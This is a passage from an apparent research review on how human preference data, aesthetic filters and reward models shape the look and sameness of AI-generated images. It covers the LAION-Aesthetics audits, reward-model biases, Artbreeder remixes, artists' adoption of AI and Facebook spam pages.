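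Fresh human comparisons address the problem of an out-of-date reward model. Lee and colleagues finish their preference optimisation with a stage that uses only human judgements, made in-house by people who know the model's faults, but they don't report how much this stage improved the pictures. *HPSv3++* gives indirect evidence that a reward model that matches human choices more closely helps. It trained the same image model twice with identical settings, once on HPSv3 and once on a newer reward model. Twelve annotators preferred the pictures from the version trained on the newer reward model 77.5% of the time, but they did not judge variety.

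Replacing the reward model with human judges would take many hours of work. Ban and colleagues' training produced 1,152 pictures at every step. If people compared them in pairs and spent ten seconds on each pair, one step would take 1.6 hours of work and a run of 300 steps would take 480 hours. Developers could instead keep the reward model and update it with people's votes on a small sample of pictures, collected at intervals.

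Models fitted to one person's taste would remove the need to average. In the example with photographs and drawings, each user would get a reward of 2 instead of 1.2. Midjourney already offers a version of this, and the commenter who blamed preference training recommends it as a way to avoid the generic Midjourney look. Weights & Biases report that personalisation is a long-term goal for Krea. But each user has to supply the votes. If each rating is a choice between two pictures, Midjourney's minimum of 40 ratings gives at most 40 bits of information, which is very little for describing a taste. A personal model may also narrow around what its user liked in the past, and if that person's taste follows what they see, the lock-in that Wei and colleagues describe could happen to individual users.

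Developers can also filter a model's output instead of training it on preferences, which keeps its full range available. On the four fifths of Bhatnagar's prompts that did not ask for a position, the picture a program picked from 16 made by the original model was about as good as one from the trained model. But each request takes about 16 times as much computation. Bhatnagar estimates that after about 134,000 prompts, the extra processor time would equal 1,000 hours of training on a graphics processor.

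### Whether human feedback has to narrow a model

Defenders of preference training can reply that the algorithm or the averaging of tastes causes the narrowing, not people's choices. The mathematical loops partly support this. Separate picks from different groups can give some protection against narrowing, which developers lose when they merge the groups into one score and train the model to maximise it. But a perfect reward model would not solve the problem, because one fixed taste narrows the output even when the choosers never err.

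Several of the experiments change the algorithm or the reward and keep most other things fixed. Liu and colleagues' two PickScore runs differed only in the penalty, so the human choices used to train PickScore did not make the collapse inevitable.

Chen and colleagues' table allows the opposite comparison, between different rewards used with the same method, Flow-GRPO. Adding a reward for matching the prompt returned the similarity of faces to its original level and tripled style coverage. Part of that improvement may reflect milder training, since the HPS score rose less. But D²-Align reached the same HPS score as Flow-GRPO with both rewards, 0.343, and had style coverage of 0.253 compared with 0.133. Two models can therefore satisfy the same stored preferences equally well and differ greatly in variety.

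There is fairly good evidence against the algorithm, but the case against averaging is mostly an argument, because none of these experiments varies whose votes go into the reward. The test of Krea's theory would vary this, but it would also need new raters from each group to judge the results, and researchers would have to measure variety as well as liking. If the model trained on a single taste pleased its own group more but produced an even smaller range of pictures, averaging would explain why the AI look is bland but not why the images are so similar.

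## Audits of whose taste the filters carry

Few researchers can afford to train an image model twice to vary whose ratings it learns from, but auditing the programs that score images is much cheaper. In an audit, researchers run a filter or reward model on images whose subject, style and origin they already know, and record which ones score highly. They then trace the human ratings the program learned from, because a skew could come from the raters, the pictures they happened to rate, or the way developers combined the ratings.

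The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is the main case, because its makers published the program, the ratings and the list of images it selected.

### How the predictor scores a picture

LAION is a German non-profit organisation that publishes datasets for AI research. Its predictor takes CLIP's list of numbers for a picture, z, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

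Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the scores come close to ratings people gave on a scale from 1 to 10. The pseudonymous RiversHaveWings (2021) had already fitted a formula of this kind to the average ratings of photographs in a collection.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, one for how much a picture resembles a landscape and one for how abstract it looks, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 5. A landscape with the numbers 0.8 and 0.1 would score 6.5, and an abstract painting with 0.1 and 0.9 would score 4.3. CLIP's real numbers don't have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same. The formula doesn't use a caption or a prompt, so a blurred photograph gets the same score whether the blur was accidental or deliberate.

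Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, reports how many of LAION-5B's 2.37 billion images with English captions reach each cut-off:

| Lowest score allowed | Images kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Scores cluster in the middle, so a small change in the cut-off greatly changes how many images pass. Raising it from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images that pass at 5. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on the images that scored 5 or more.

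### What passes the cut-off

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on three collections: the 1.2 billion web images that had already passed a score cut-off of 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. They mainly compared images scoring above and below 6.5, a cut-off researchers often use to choose pictures for fine-tuning.

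For the web images, they counted words in the captions and calculated

PMI = log( P(word and high score) / (P(word) · P(high score)) )

The measure is zero if a word appears in the captions of high-scoring images exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive if it appears more often. Of the tested words for groups of people, "woman" and "women" had the highest value. Captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely than chance to belong to high-scoring images, and captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely. The high-scoring set has 15,706 captions that mention women, 102 with the word "gay" and 9 with the word "transgender".

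Krea had noticed the same tilt towards women, but captions are weak evidence for its cause. Buschek and Thorp explain in *Models All The Way Down* that the captions come from text attached to images on web pages, which often describes what site owners want search engines to find. The caption for a portrait of a man may not include the word "man". More than half of the high-scoring images came from 25 web domains, several of them places where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. The predictor may give high scores to images because they show women, or because they are the kind of picture whose sellers mention women in the caption.

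The museum's records are more reliable. These are eight of its 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
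| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Only 177 museum images scored 6.5 or more, and none came from the African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Japanese woodblock prints, nearly all by Hokusai and Hiroshige, made up 60 of the 177. Taylor and colleagues call this pattern an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white Western tastes, and they point out that Western artists have long borrowed from Japan.

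Their figures suggest that much of the difference comes from the medium, as they partly acknowledge. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have revered for centuries, has the lowest. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects were made. But a culture that mostly carved, wove or cast its art will still lose more of it to the filter than one that painted on canvas, even if the formula contains nothing about origin. At the cut-off of 5 used for Stable Diffusion, 15 of the museum's 19 departments would lose more than half of their images.

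WikiArt avoids this problem because it consists of pictures. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, as did 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. One of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Dalí's or Warhol's did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The collection has about 6 Impressionist pictures for every Cubist one, but the ratio rises to 23 to 1 among pictures that score at least 6 and 54 to 1 among those that score at least 6.5.

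Cityscapes were the highest-scoring genre, with 12% scoring 6.5 or more, but if all of Cortès's and Blanchard's pictures count as cityscapes, the two painters supply 70% of the high-scoring ones. Without them, the figure drops to 4%, about the same as for landscapes. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor really measures photorealism, but "recognisable scenes on a flat surface" would describe the results better, because Impressionist paintings score as well as realist ones, and Hokusai's pictures also score well without looking like photographs.

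### Where the ratings came from

The second half of the audit is a trace ethnography, which reconstructs how people worked from the documents they left behind. Taylor and colleagues used LAION's announcement, code repositories, dataset descriptions and a ten-minute explanatory video that they found through an old chat message. The ratings came from three places:

| Source | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
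|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of the contest site dpchallenge.com | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Photographers therefore had the most influence. Buschek and Thorp looked up the contest site's 50 most active reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

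The contest ratings also differed in meaning from the others because members scored each photograph against the theme of a contest, such as skyscapes, so an 8 in one contest is not comparable to an 8 in another. Photographs in contests about fear and similar themes tended to get lower scores, and a program that learns from the scores without the themes can easily learn to treat frightening pictures as bad. The AVA paper reports that the photographs people disagreed about were often unconventional. The dataset kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, but LAION used only the average in training.

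Simulacra Aesthetic Captions also matters here because its raters judged machine-made pictures. Volunteers on Discord typed prompts, a bot returned images from early models, and people scored them from 1 to 10. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports over 238,000 images from more than 40,000 prompts, with over 176,000 ratings. The bot's page, JD-P's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, gives its purpose as training models that guide generated images towards "better satisfying human preferences". The first version of the predictor learned only from 5,000 of these ratings. People's reactions to early generated pictures thus helped decide which web images would train Stable Diffusion. This feedback did not require generated pictures in the training data.

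The makers warned that the raters were largely Western, educated and rich, and mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". They also said that a handful of users dominated the ratings, and Taylor and colleagues found that the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of them.

Judgements can be collected from a broader pool of annotators. For *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) collected over two million judgements from annotators around the world on 4,512 generated images, though they work for Rapidata, the company whose annotation technology they used.

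Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, combined the three sources and, according to his video, decided how to mix them by his own "subjective taste". He also chose the simple formula by looking at the pictures it ranked highest, although more complicated versions had slightly smaller errors, according to the announcement. Taylor and colleagues say that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his taste alone. That seems too strong, since all the formulas he chose among had learned from other people's ratings, millions of them from photographers. He also asked for volunteers to improve on his work, but LAION had not released a replacement by January 2026.

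### Reward models and pictures that are meant to be ugly

A reward model scores a picture against its prompt, so it could in principle give a high score to an ugly picture that someone asked for. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models do this. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 ordinary captions to request effects that raters usually dislike, such as murky light, broken objects or a gloomy mood. Image models generated a picture from each version. Each reward model then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, and passed if it gave the higher score to the picture that fitted that caption.

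HPSv3, a recent version of the Human Preference Score, passed 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. HPSv2.1 passed 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. CLIP, which has no preference training, passed 91% of the time, and BLIP, a similar matching program, passed 97%, so the failures aren't due to prompts being too hard for a program to match. Another AI model decided which picture fitted, but human judges largely agreed with it.

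For a cleaner comparison, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and used an image editor to make the same faces angry, frightened or sad. When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. They also gathered 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or harsh exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. HPSv3 rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt described the effect in the photograph.

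Guo and colleagues regard this as what the developers intended, since these programs do find pictures that most people like, but they object to the aim. They argue that when a model overrides an explicit request with something prettier, it teaches users that their own taste is wrong and pushes them towards the majority's. They accept that a commercial product can aim to please most people by default, as long as it doesn't override what the user asked for, and they point out that some commercial models already have pleasing defaults and follow requests well.

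PickScore also learned from human choices but passed more than twice as often as HPSv3, which weakens any claim that human votes always have this effect. The two models' developers collected votes differently. HPSv3's annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and its developers kept only pairs on which the annotators almost completely agreed. This removed the pictures that divide people, which probably include most of the deliberately ugly ones. The models also differ in size and design, so the audit can't establish the cause.

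Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one bias from the raters to the output. They asked 47 people to rank faces that they said were generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher. Asking about image quality instead of aesthetic preference reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. When the researchers simulated a leaderboard from these rankings, attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points. The preference training described earlier gained 20 to 78 points on Arena, so a model could climb a leaderboard noticeably just by drawing better-looking people.

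They then edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, one at a time, and checked which edits went with higher scores. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49), another reward model. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose annotators' instructions put the least weight on personal taste. The LAION predictor showed no clear pattern. On real photographs, HPSv3's correlation was 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in its scores.

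### How much people disagree

The few direct comparisons between groups suggest that it matters who rates the images, though mostly because individual tastes differ so much.

*Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* had 46 Chinese and Western participants rate the beauty of the same Chinese and Western paintings. Neither style scored reliably higher overall, but the difference between the styles depended on which group was rating. This interaction explained about 17% of the variation not explained by other factors. A filter trained on one group's ratings would have ranked the paintings differently from a filter trained on the other's, although 46 participants are too few to show much about Chinese and Western taste in general.

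Professionals don't agree with each other much either. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers who compared the same pairs of app screens chose the same one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers ranked posters, logos and other designs by four image models. The results imply that two designers agreed on a pair from 55% of the time on colour harmony to 61% on whether the requested text was right. Ordinary raters in the HPSv2 test data, judging more photographic pictures, agreed about 65% of the time.

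Zhu and colleagues also compared the scoring programs with the majority choice of five designers. The LAION predictor matched it 49.9% of the time and HPSv2.1 54.3%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. A small program trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. Designers' taste can evidently be learned to some extent, but not from votes cast by different kinds of people on different kinds of pictures.

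Evidence on artists and lay people is thinner. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) had both groups pick one of four generated variants and found no significant difference in how similar their picks were to a reference image, as measured by a program (p = 0.71). This tested skill at a task more than taste. *Warm, lively, rough?* asked people about the effects of artworks, such as warmth or liveliness, and found that people who knew more about art agreed with each other no more than people who knew less. Hiring experts as raters would change whose taste a filter carries, but they would not agree with each other any more than lay people do.

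For *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall had 165 new people compare photographs from an existing rated collection. Scores calculated from their choices correlated at only 0.27 with the collection's original average ratings. Some of that gap must be noise, since each photograph appeared in only a few comparisons. The instructions had also changed, asking what people enjoyed instead of what had aesthetic quality. The differences between participants are more telling. The original averages predicted one participant's answers 29% of the time and another's 58%, and for 12 participants they did worse than guessing. Gender, education and the other recorded characteristics did not generally explain these differences, so balancing a panel by demographics might not make it represent everyone's taste.

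### Why developers filter anyway

LAION-5B, like Tencent's collection, is too large for anyone to check by hand, so developers have to select images automatically. The collection would not be neutral even without the aesthetic filter. Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million images from Pinterest, 140 million from the e-commerce platform Shopify and 72 million from a slide presentation site. LAION had also already used CLIP to drop images that didn't match their captions, and raising the threshold for a match by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million.

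An average rating is also a reasonable guess when nothing is known about the user. In the HPSv2 test data, a single rater agrees with the majority of five about 79% of the time. Zhu and colleagues argue that even their designers share a weak common taste, because majority votes rarely formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If they are right, collecting more votes would make that taste clearer. But their test can't rule out two opposed camps, since the larger camp would win every comparison and no cycle would appear. In that case, averaging would override the smaller camp's preferences.

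Taylor and colleagues would keep automatic measures but label them honestly, so that a developer who filters for realism says so. That would help people choose between models, but how much realism to select for would still be a matter of somebody's taste.

### From a skewed filter to a skewed model

None of these audits shows how much the LAION predictor's bias changed any finished model. The clearest figures are for a cut-off of 6.5, which keeps one image in 3,800, but Stable Diffusion's developers used a cut-off of 5. Their training set still had 600 million images, enough to include many abstract paintings, and a model may need only a few thousand examples to learn a rare style. Later fine-tuning and preference training can reinforce or reverse the filter's effects. Most companies no longer disclose what they use to filter images.

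*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that image generators draw faces people find more attractive than real ones, and do so unevenly by race. Web photographs, aesthetic filters and reward models could each produce that result, so auditing the output doesn't show whose taste the filters carry. In *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?*, Goree blames the filters for part of the look of AI art, but illustrates the claim with examples and does not measure it.

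Reward models are easier to test, because researchers can apply one to a generator and watch what changes. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on human-preference scores, and as training went on, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also asked the model PixArt-α for "an unattractive face". A program rated the faces 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average was 0.87 after the researchers adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Guo and colleagues found that a version of FLUX trained partly on HPSv2.1 drew angry faces much less reliably than the ordinary version and happy faces more reliably. Yet a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore followed requests for unattractive effects about as often as the original did. A bias in the reward can affect the images, but how much depends on the reward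 and the training.

Mannering and colleagues removed most of the link between attractiveness and score by subtracting a correction, which cut one correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator with the corrected scores. Training two copies of a generator, one with the corrected scores and one with the originals, would show how much of the change in faces the bias causes. To test a data filter in a similar way, researchers could train one model on images that score above 5 and another on an equal number chosen at random, with the same captions and no later tuning. The MOSS-Image developers compared models in much this way and found that their filter harmed the rendering of text, which an audit of the rejected pictures probably would not have revealed.

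## Observation of platforms where people share and choose images

People on sharing sites choose among millions of generated pictures for their own reasons, and researchers can observe far more choices there than they could collect in a laboratory. But researchers can't control who sees which picture, and they have no copy of the site where pictures succeed at random for comparison. The evidence is therefore good for identifying which pictures spread, but much weaker for explaining why.

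### Likes and remixes on Artbreeder

Since April 2024, the image-breeding site Artbreeder has held daily "remix parties". The site posts one picture, and users combine pictures and text prompts to build on it or on another user's entry. Artbreeder instructs them to keep some aspect of the original and add their own twist. Everyone can see the entries on a timeline and like them.

Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, analysed 130,882 images from 368 parties over 13 months. The site records which pictures went into each remix, so they could count the remixes other users made from a picture as well as its likes.

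The researchers turned each picture into a list of numbers with a version of CLIP. They trained a second program on half of the parties to estimate how common each kind of picture was, then applied it to the other half. A picture counted as novel if the program gave it a low probability. They measured complexity as the number of separate regions that another program found in the picture.

The statistical model sets the expected number of likes equal to e^(a + b₁·novelty + b₂·complexity + …) and uses the same form for remixes. Each coefficient b therefore corresponds to a percentage change in the expected count when its property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

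| Property | Coefficient for likes | Coefficient for remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.040 (+4.1%) | −0.012 (−1.2%) |
| Complexity | 0.002 (no clear effect) | −0.070 (−6.8%) |
| Distance from its own parents | −0.011 (−1.1%) | 0.040 (+4.1%) |
| Number of people at the party | −0.241 (−21%) | 0.075 (+7.8%) |
| Lateness of entry | −0.238 (−21%) | −0.437 (−35%) |

More novel pictures got slightly more likes but slightly fewer remixes. If a typical picture got 100 likes and 100 remixes, one that was a standard deviation more novel would get about 104 likes and 99 remixes. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that consumers prefer novelty and producers avoid it, which is a stronger claim than such small effects support. Entry time mattered far more, presumably in part because late entries had less time to attract attention. The model explains only 9% of the variation in remixes, and the researchers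 advise caution about the remix result.

The third row of the table further complicates that conclusion, because pictures that differed more from their own parents got more remixes. Users may have been happy to build on a picture that departed from its parent, as long as it was still fairly familiar and simple enough to work with.

### Why liking and copying differ

People can like a picture as a finished thing with one click, but to remix it they have to treat it as material and imagine doing something with it. A crowded, strange scene may be a pleasure to look at but leave nothing to add. Youngblood and colleagues compare this with hip-hop and electronic music, where producers often sample drum breaks, which are simple and easy to alter. The party's instructions may also have had some effect, since keeping an aspect of a picture while adding a twist is harder when the picture is very odd.

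A remix also makes a picture an ancestor of later ones, as a high rating did in DarwinTunes, so it acts as feedback to the collection even though the image model stays the same. A like has no such direct effect, although it may draw other users' attention to the picture.

If Picsart's members behave like Artbreeder's, the reward model trained on Picsart remixes partly learned which pictures are easy to edit. A reward model trained on likes would have a slight bias in the opposite direction on novelty.

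### Drift towards steampunk

Youngblood and colleagues also report that pictures became less novel, less complex and more alike as a party went on, converging on themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. They identified these themes by eye from a map of the pictures. Their statistical results are less clear-cut than the summary.

Pictures entered one standard deviation later were only 0.010 standard deviations less novel. Depth, the number of remixing steps between a picture and the party's first image, had a coefficient of −0.003, with a range from −0.009 to 0.003 that includes no effect. Deeper pictures were very slightly more complex and stayed closer to their own parents (−0.038). The loss of novelty is therefore tied to time, but not clearly to depth.

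Depth may still matter, because these coefficients compare pictures whose parents were equally novel. If a lineage became duller because each picture inherited some dullness from the last, the coefficient for parents' novelty would capture much of that decline instead of the coefficient for depth.

A rough calculation suggests that users' choices of what to remix contributed little to the drift. The coefficient of −0.012 means that the pictures people choose to remix are on average 0.012 standard deviations less novel than the pictures on offer. The parents' novelty predicts the child's with a coefficient of 0.457, so remixes keep a bit less than half of any departure from the average. Over many generations, the loss of novelty levels off at 0.012 × 0.457 / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.01 standard deviations. The same calculation for complexity gives about 0.06.

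The remixing itself probably mattered more. The two strongest predictors of a child picture's novelty are its parents' novelty and the novelty of its text prompt (0.253). Pictures with more parents tended to be less novel (−0.130), while those whose parents differed more from each other tended to be slightly more novel (0.030). In Hintze and colleagues' loop, where nobody chose, pictures drifted to lighthouses and grand interiors. At the remix parties, people chose and combined the pictures and wrote the prompts, and the pictures still converged. Human involvement evidently doesn't prevent convergence, but we can't tell whether it slowed it without a comparison to parties that remixed pictures at random.

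### Artists who start using AI

Artbreeder's users all worked with AI, but a general art-sharing site also has artists who don't, so researchers can compare the two groups. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of one large platform, about 5,800 of whom were known to have adopted AI. They compared how each adopter's work changed after the first AI-assisted post with how non-adopters' work changed over the same period.

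Adopters posted about 7 more works in the first month than they otherwise would have, and 15 more in the second. Their output then fell, but settled above its earlier level. The share of views that led to a favourite, the site's equivalent of a like, rose more slowly, from about 2% before adoption to 3% by the sixth month.

Meanwhile, the works became more alike. To measure the novelty of content, Zhou and Lee had a program describe each picture in words, then compared the description with those of earlier works. To measure visual novelty, they compared the pictures' appearance directly. Average novelty fell on both measures. The most novel visual style in a month also became less novel over time. The most novel content became more novel, although this result was only marginally significant.

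The higher rate of favourites does not prove that selection works, because Zhou and Lee could see only what artists published. An artist who generated 40 pictures and posted the best 4 looks the same in their data as one who generated 4 and posted them all. Zhou and Lee do suggest that the artists who gain most are those who have good ideas and filter the model's output well, and they connect this with Campbell's blind variation and selective retention, but they call this part of their discussion speculative.

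Favourites per view also depend on who is viewing. If the site got better at showing AI pictures to people who enjoy them, the rate would rise without any change in the pictures. The researchers' tests give some evidence against a different explanation, that artists who felt newly inspired both took up AI and posted more, but they don't show what pleased the audience.

Audiences seem to have rewarded new subjects more than new styles. Adopters whose content became more novel tended to earn more favourites per view, while those whose visual style was the most unusual before adoption may have earned fewer as it became more unusual. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with Artbreeder, where novelty was also associated with slightly more likes.

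### More attempts, fewer discoveries per attempt

The more pictures someone posts, the more novel their most novel one tends to be. If novelty follows a bell curve, the most novel of 10 pictures is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the most novel of 20 is 1.87 above it. Doubling an artist's output would therefore tend to raise their peak novelty even if their imagination didn't change.

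Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tested this explanation with 31,076 artists over 27 months. They placed the subject of each work as a point in an abstract space and drew the smallest boundary without dents that enclosed all the points. The works at the corners have the most extreme subjects, so they counted how many corners came from each group.

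From early 2022, when Midjourney's first version appeared, AI users contributed on average 2.2% more corner works than similar non-users. When Zhou and colleagues recalculated as if both groups had produced the same number of works, AI users contributed 2.1% fewer. AI users had a lower rate of discovery per work but made up for it by producing more works. The researchers found no sign that working with AI helped people reach new ideas except by letting them make more works.

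The most productive 10% of AI users supplied nearly 35% of their group's corner works before image models arrived, and a larger share after Midjourney's release. Their share then fell to about 23% by the end of 2023, as openly available models spread and more people made occasional discoveries. Among non-users, the top 10% supplied more than 30% throughout.

A corner work is unusual but not necessarily good. Zhou and colleagues point out that Picasso's combination of Western and African art might fall well inside the boundary, because each ingredient already existed. The platform also serves mainly hobbyists. Still, if the number of unusual pictures is growing while their share of the total shrinks, finding them takes more filtering than before, and whoever does that filtering gains influence.

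### What people ask for and what gets liked

Some of the sameness starts with the prompts. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) compared three collections of prompts, one from Stable Diffusion (2022) and two from Midjourney (2022 and 2023). They gathered more than 3 million prompts and kept about 2.6 million after removing incomplete and repeated ones. Most of the popular terms described the picture's surface appearance, such as "cinematic", "8k" and "highly detailed".

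One of the most common phrases in prompts in 2022 was "trending on artstation". ArtStation is a site where games and entertainment artists show their portfolios, so people were asking the model for the kind of picture that was popular there. According to McCormack and colleagues, early versions of Stable Diffusion needed terms like this to produce good pictures, and its introductory guides recommended them. The model may have learned what popular pictures looked like from training captions that recorded popularity, which is what Gwern's argument requires. It may equally have learned only what ArtStation pictures look like, whether or not they were popular.

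By late 2023 the phrase was no longer among the ten most common terms, because newer models didn't require it. People had used it partly to compensate for a weak model, and not just as a matter of taste.

Requests also became less concentrated as more people joined. Of the 2022 Midjourney prompts that named anyone, 4.1% named one digital painter, Craig Mullins. In 2023 the most popular name was the film director Wes Anderson, at 0.5%. The number of users in the samples grew from 1,681 to 34,429 between those years, and the early users especially liked fantasy and game art. The range of requests can widen as more people join, even if each person's prompt remains conventional.

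Prompt wording affects how varied the pictures are. *Patterns of Creativity* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2024) compared 975 Stable Diffusion portraits made from prompts with unusual vocabulary to 975 made from prompts with common vocabulary. In a space where similar pictures lie close together, the portraits from unusual prompts were on average 6.75 units from the centre of their cluster, compared with 5.42 for those from common prompts.

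They then asked which prompts led to popular pictures on Civitai, a site where people share generated images and customised versions of Stable Diffusion. Using about 200,000 images, they predicted the number of likes from the prompt's subject, its originality and whether the image was sexually explicit. Subject matter predicted likes better than originality did. Feminine subjects in the prompt were associated with about 4.4 extra likes, striking angles with 3.7, fantasy with 3.3, adjectives of beauty or charm with 3.2 and details of breasts with 2.8.

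The general pattern is more reliable than these exact figures. The coefficient for feminine subjects is about 150 times its standard error, which should give a p-value far smaller than the reported 0.0026. The paper also reports that its model explains 83% of the variation in likes from the prompt alone, without the poster's following or the picture itself. That would be remarkable on a site where popularity normally attracts more popularity.

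Civitai's audience is also unusual. The share of images rated above PG-13 rose from 55% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. People who dislike such pictures presumably look elsewhere, so likes on the site measure the taste of those who stay. The Civitai result needn't conflict with Artbreeder's, since a picture can be ordinary or strange regardless of how rare the words in its prompt are.

### Images chosen for attention on Facebook

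Artists on these sites want people to like their pictures, but many of the people posting generated images on Facebook used them to build an audience for spam or scams. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 generated images. Half of these Pages had more than 81,000 followers. Spam Pages sent people to websites full of advertisements, and scam Pages tried to sell products that did not exist or to obtain personal details.

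The pictures were often popular. A former cooking Page posted a generated image of a kitchen that received 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023 and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, drew 209,000 reactions with the caption "Made it with my own hands!" Houses and cabins appeared on 43 of the Pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13.

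Captions can make it hard to tell what people were choosing. Pages posted pictures of children beside paintings or cakes that the children had supposedly made, and many commenters offered congratulations. They were encouraging a child whom the picture had led them to believe was real. A developer who treated those reactions as votes for the picture would not be measuring people's preferences about images.

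Facebook selects which images to show users before they can react to them. Posts from sources that a user doesn't follow rose from 8% of Feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the Feed promoted generated images because it favours posts likely to attract reactions and comments. They saw more of these images in their own Feeds after clicking on some for their research. The kitchen image got 1.9 million reactions from 40 million views, so about 95% of views produced none. A ranking based on reactions depends mostly on the few people who respond and provides little information about those who scroll past.

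Selection here favored images that attracted attention, and Page owners appear to have learned from it. Unconnected Pages used the same captions and similar subjects, and several older spam Pages switched from posting links to posting eye-catching generated pictures. This feedback reached the people who write the prompts, but nothing in the study indicates that it changed the image models.

Some of the attention didn't come from real admirers. Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, and some had been stolen. A touring band's Page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" and gained 300,000 more within about a week, before it had posted enough to explain the growth. DiResta and Goldstein selected Pages that used many generated images to build an audience, so their sample can't show how often such images fail to attract one, or whether photographs would have done as well.

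### The "Machinic Taste" argument

Drawing on pictures like these, the designer Ruby Justice Thelot (2026) argues in *Machinic Taste* that slop answers "a very specific reward function" and isn't just carelessly made. Automated systems produce huge numbers of images, and the ones people see, which Thelot calls the "cream of the slop", are those that earned views, likes or comments.

Thelot also argues that creators adapt both to their audience and to the algorithm that decides what the audience sees, citing YouTube thumbnails with a big face, a big expression and big text. Thelot adds that as bots come to view, like and comment in large numbers, this activity stops representing human desire, and images start to suit the taste of machines.

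The claim about reward is persuasive, and the Facebook Pages illustrate it well. It also implies that strange pictures in a feed show which images attracted reactions, but are very little evidence of what image models usually draw or what most viewers enjoy, though people often make that inference. The forum argument attributed slop to the speed and strength of feedback, while Thelot emphasizes what the feedback measures. Thelot's explanation seems better, because fast feedback based on lasting enjoyment should produce different results from fast feedback based on comments.

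Thelot's argument for machine taste is much weaker. It relies on an estimate from the internet company Cloudflare that over half of web traffic may come from bots, but a bot that loads a page to copy its text isn't choosing among pictures. Bots that give likes usually do so because someone has paid for them, and those likes reflect the customer's preference. The fake followers on Facebook show that an image can succeed with fake accounts and still serve a human purpose.

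### Culling at volume

When uploads grow faster than people can look at or listen to them, most must go unseen or unheard. The clearest figures come from music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the streaming service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in July 2026, and that these made up more than half of all tracks delivered on peak days. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) puts their share of streams at only 1% to 3%.

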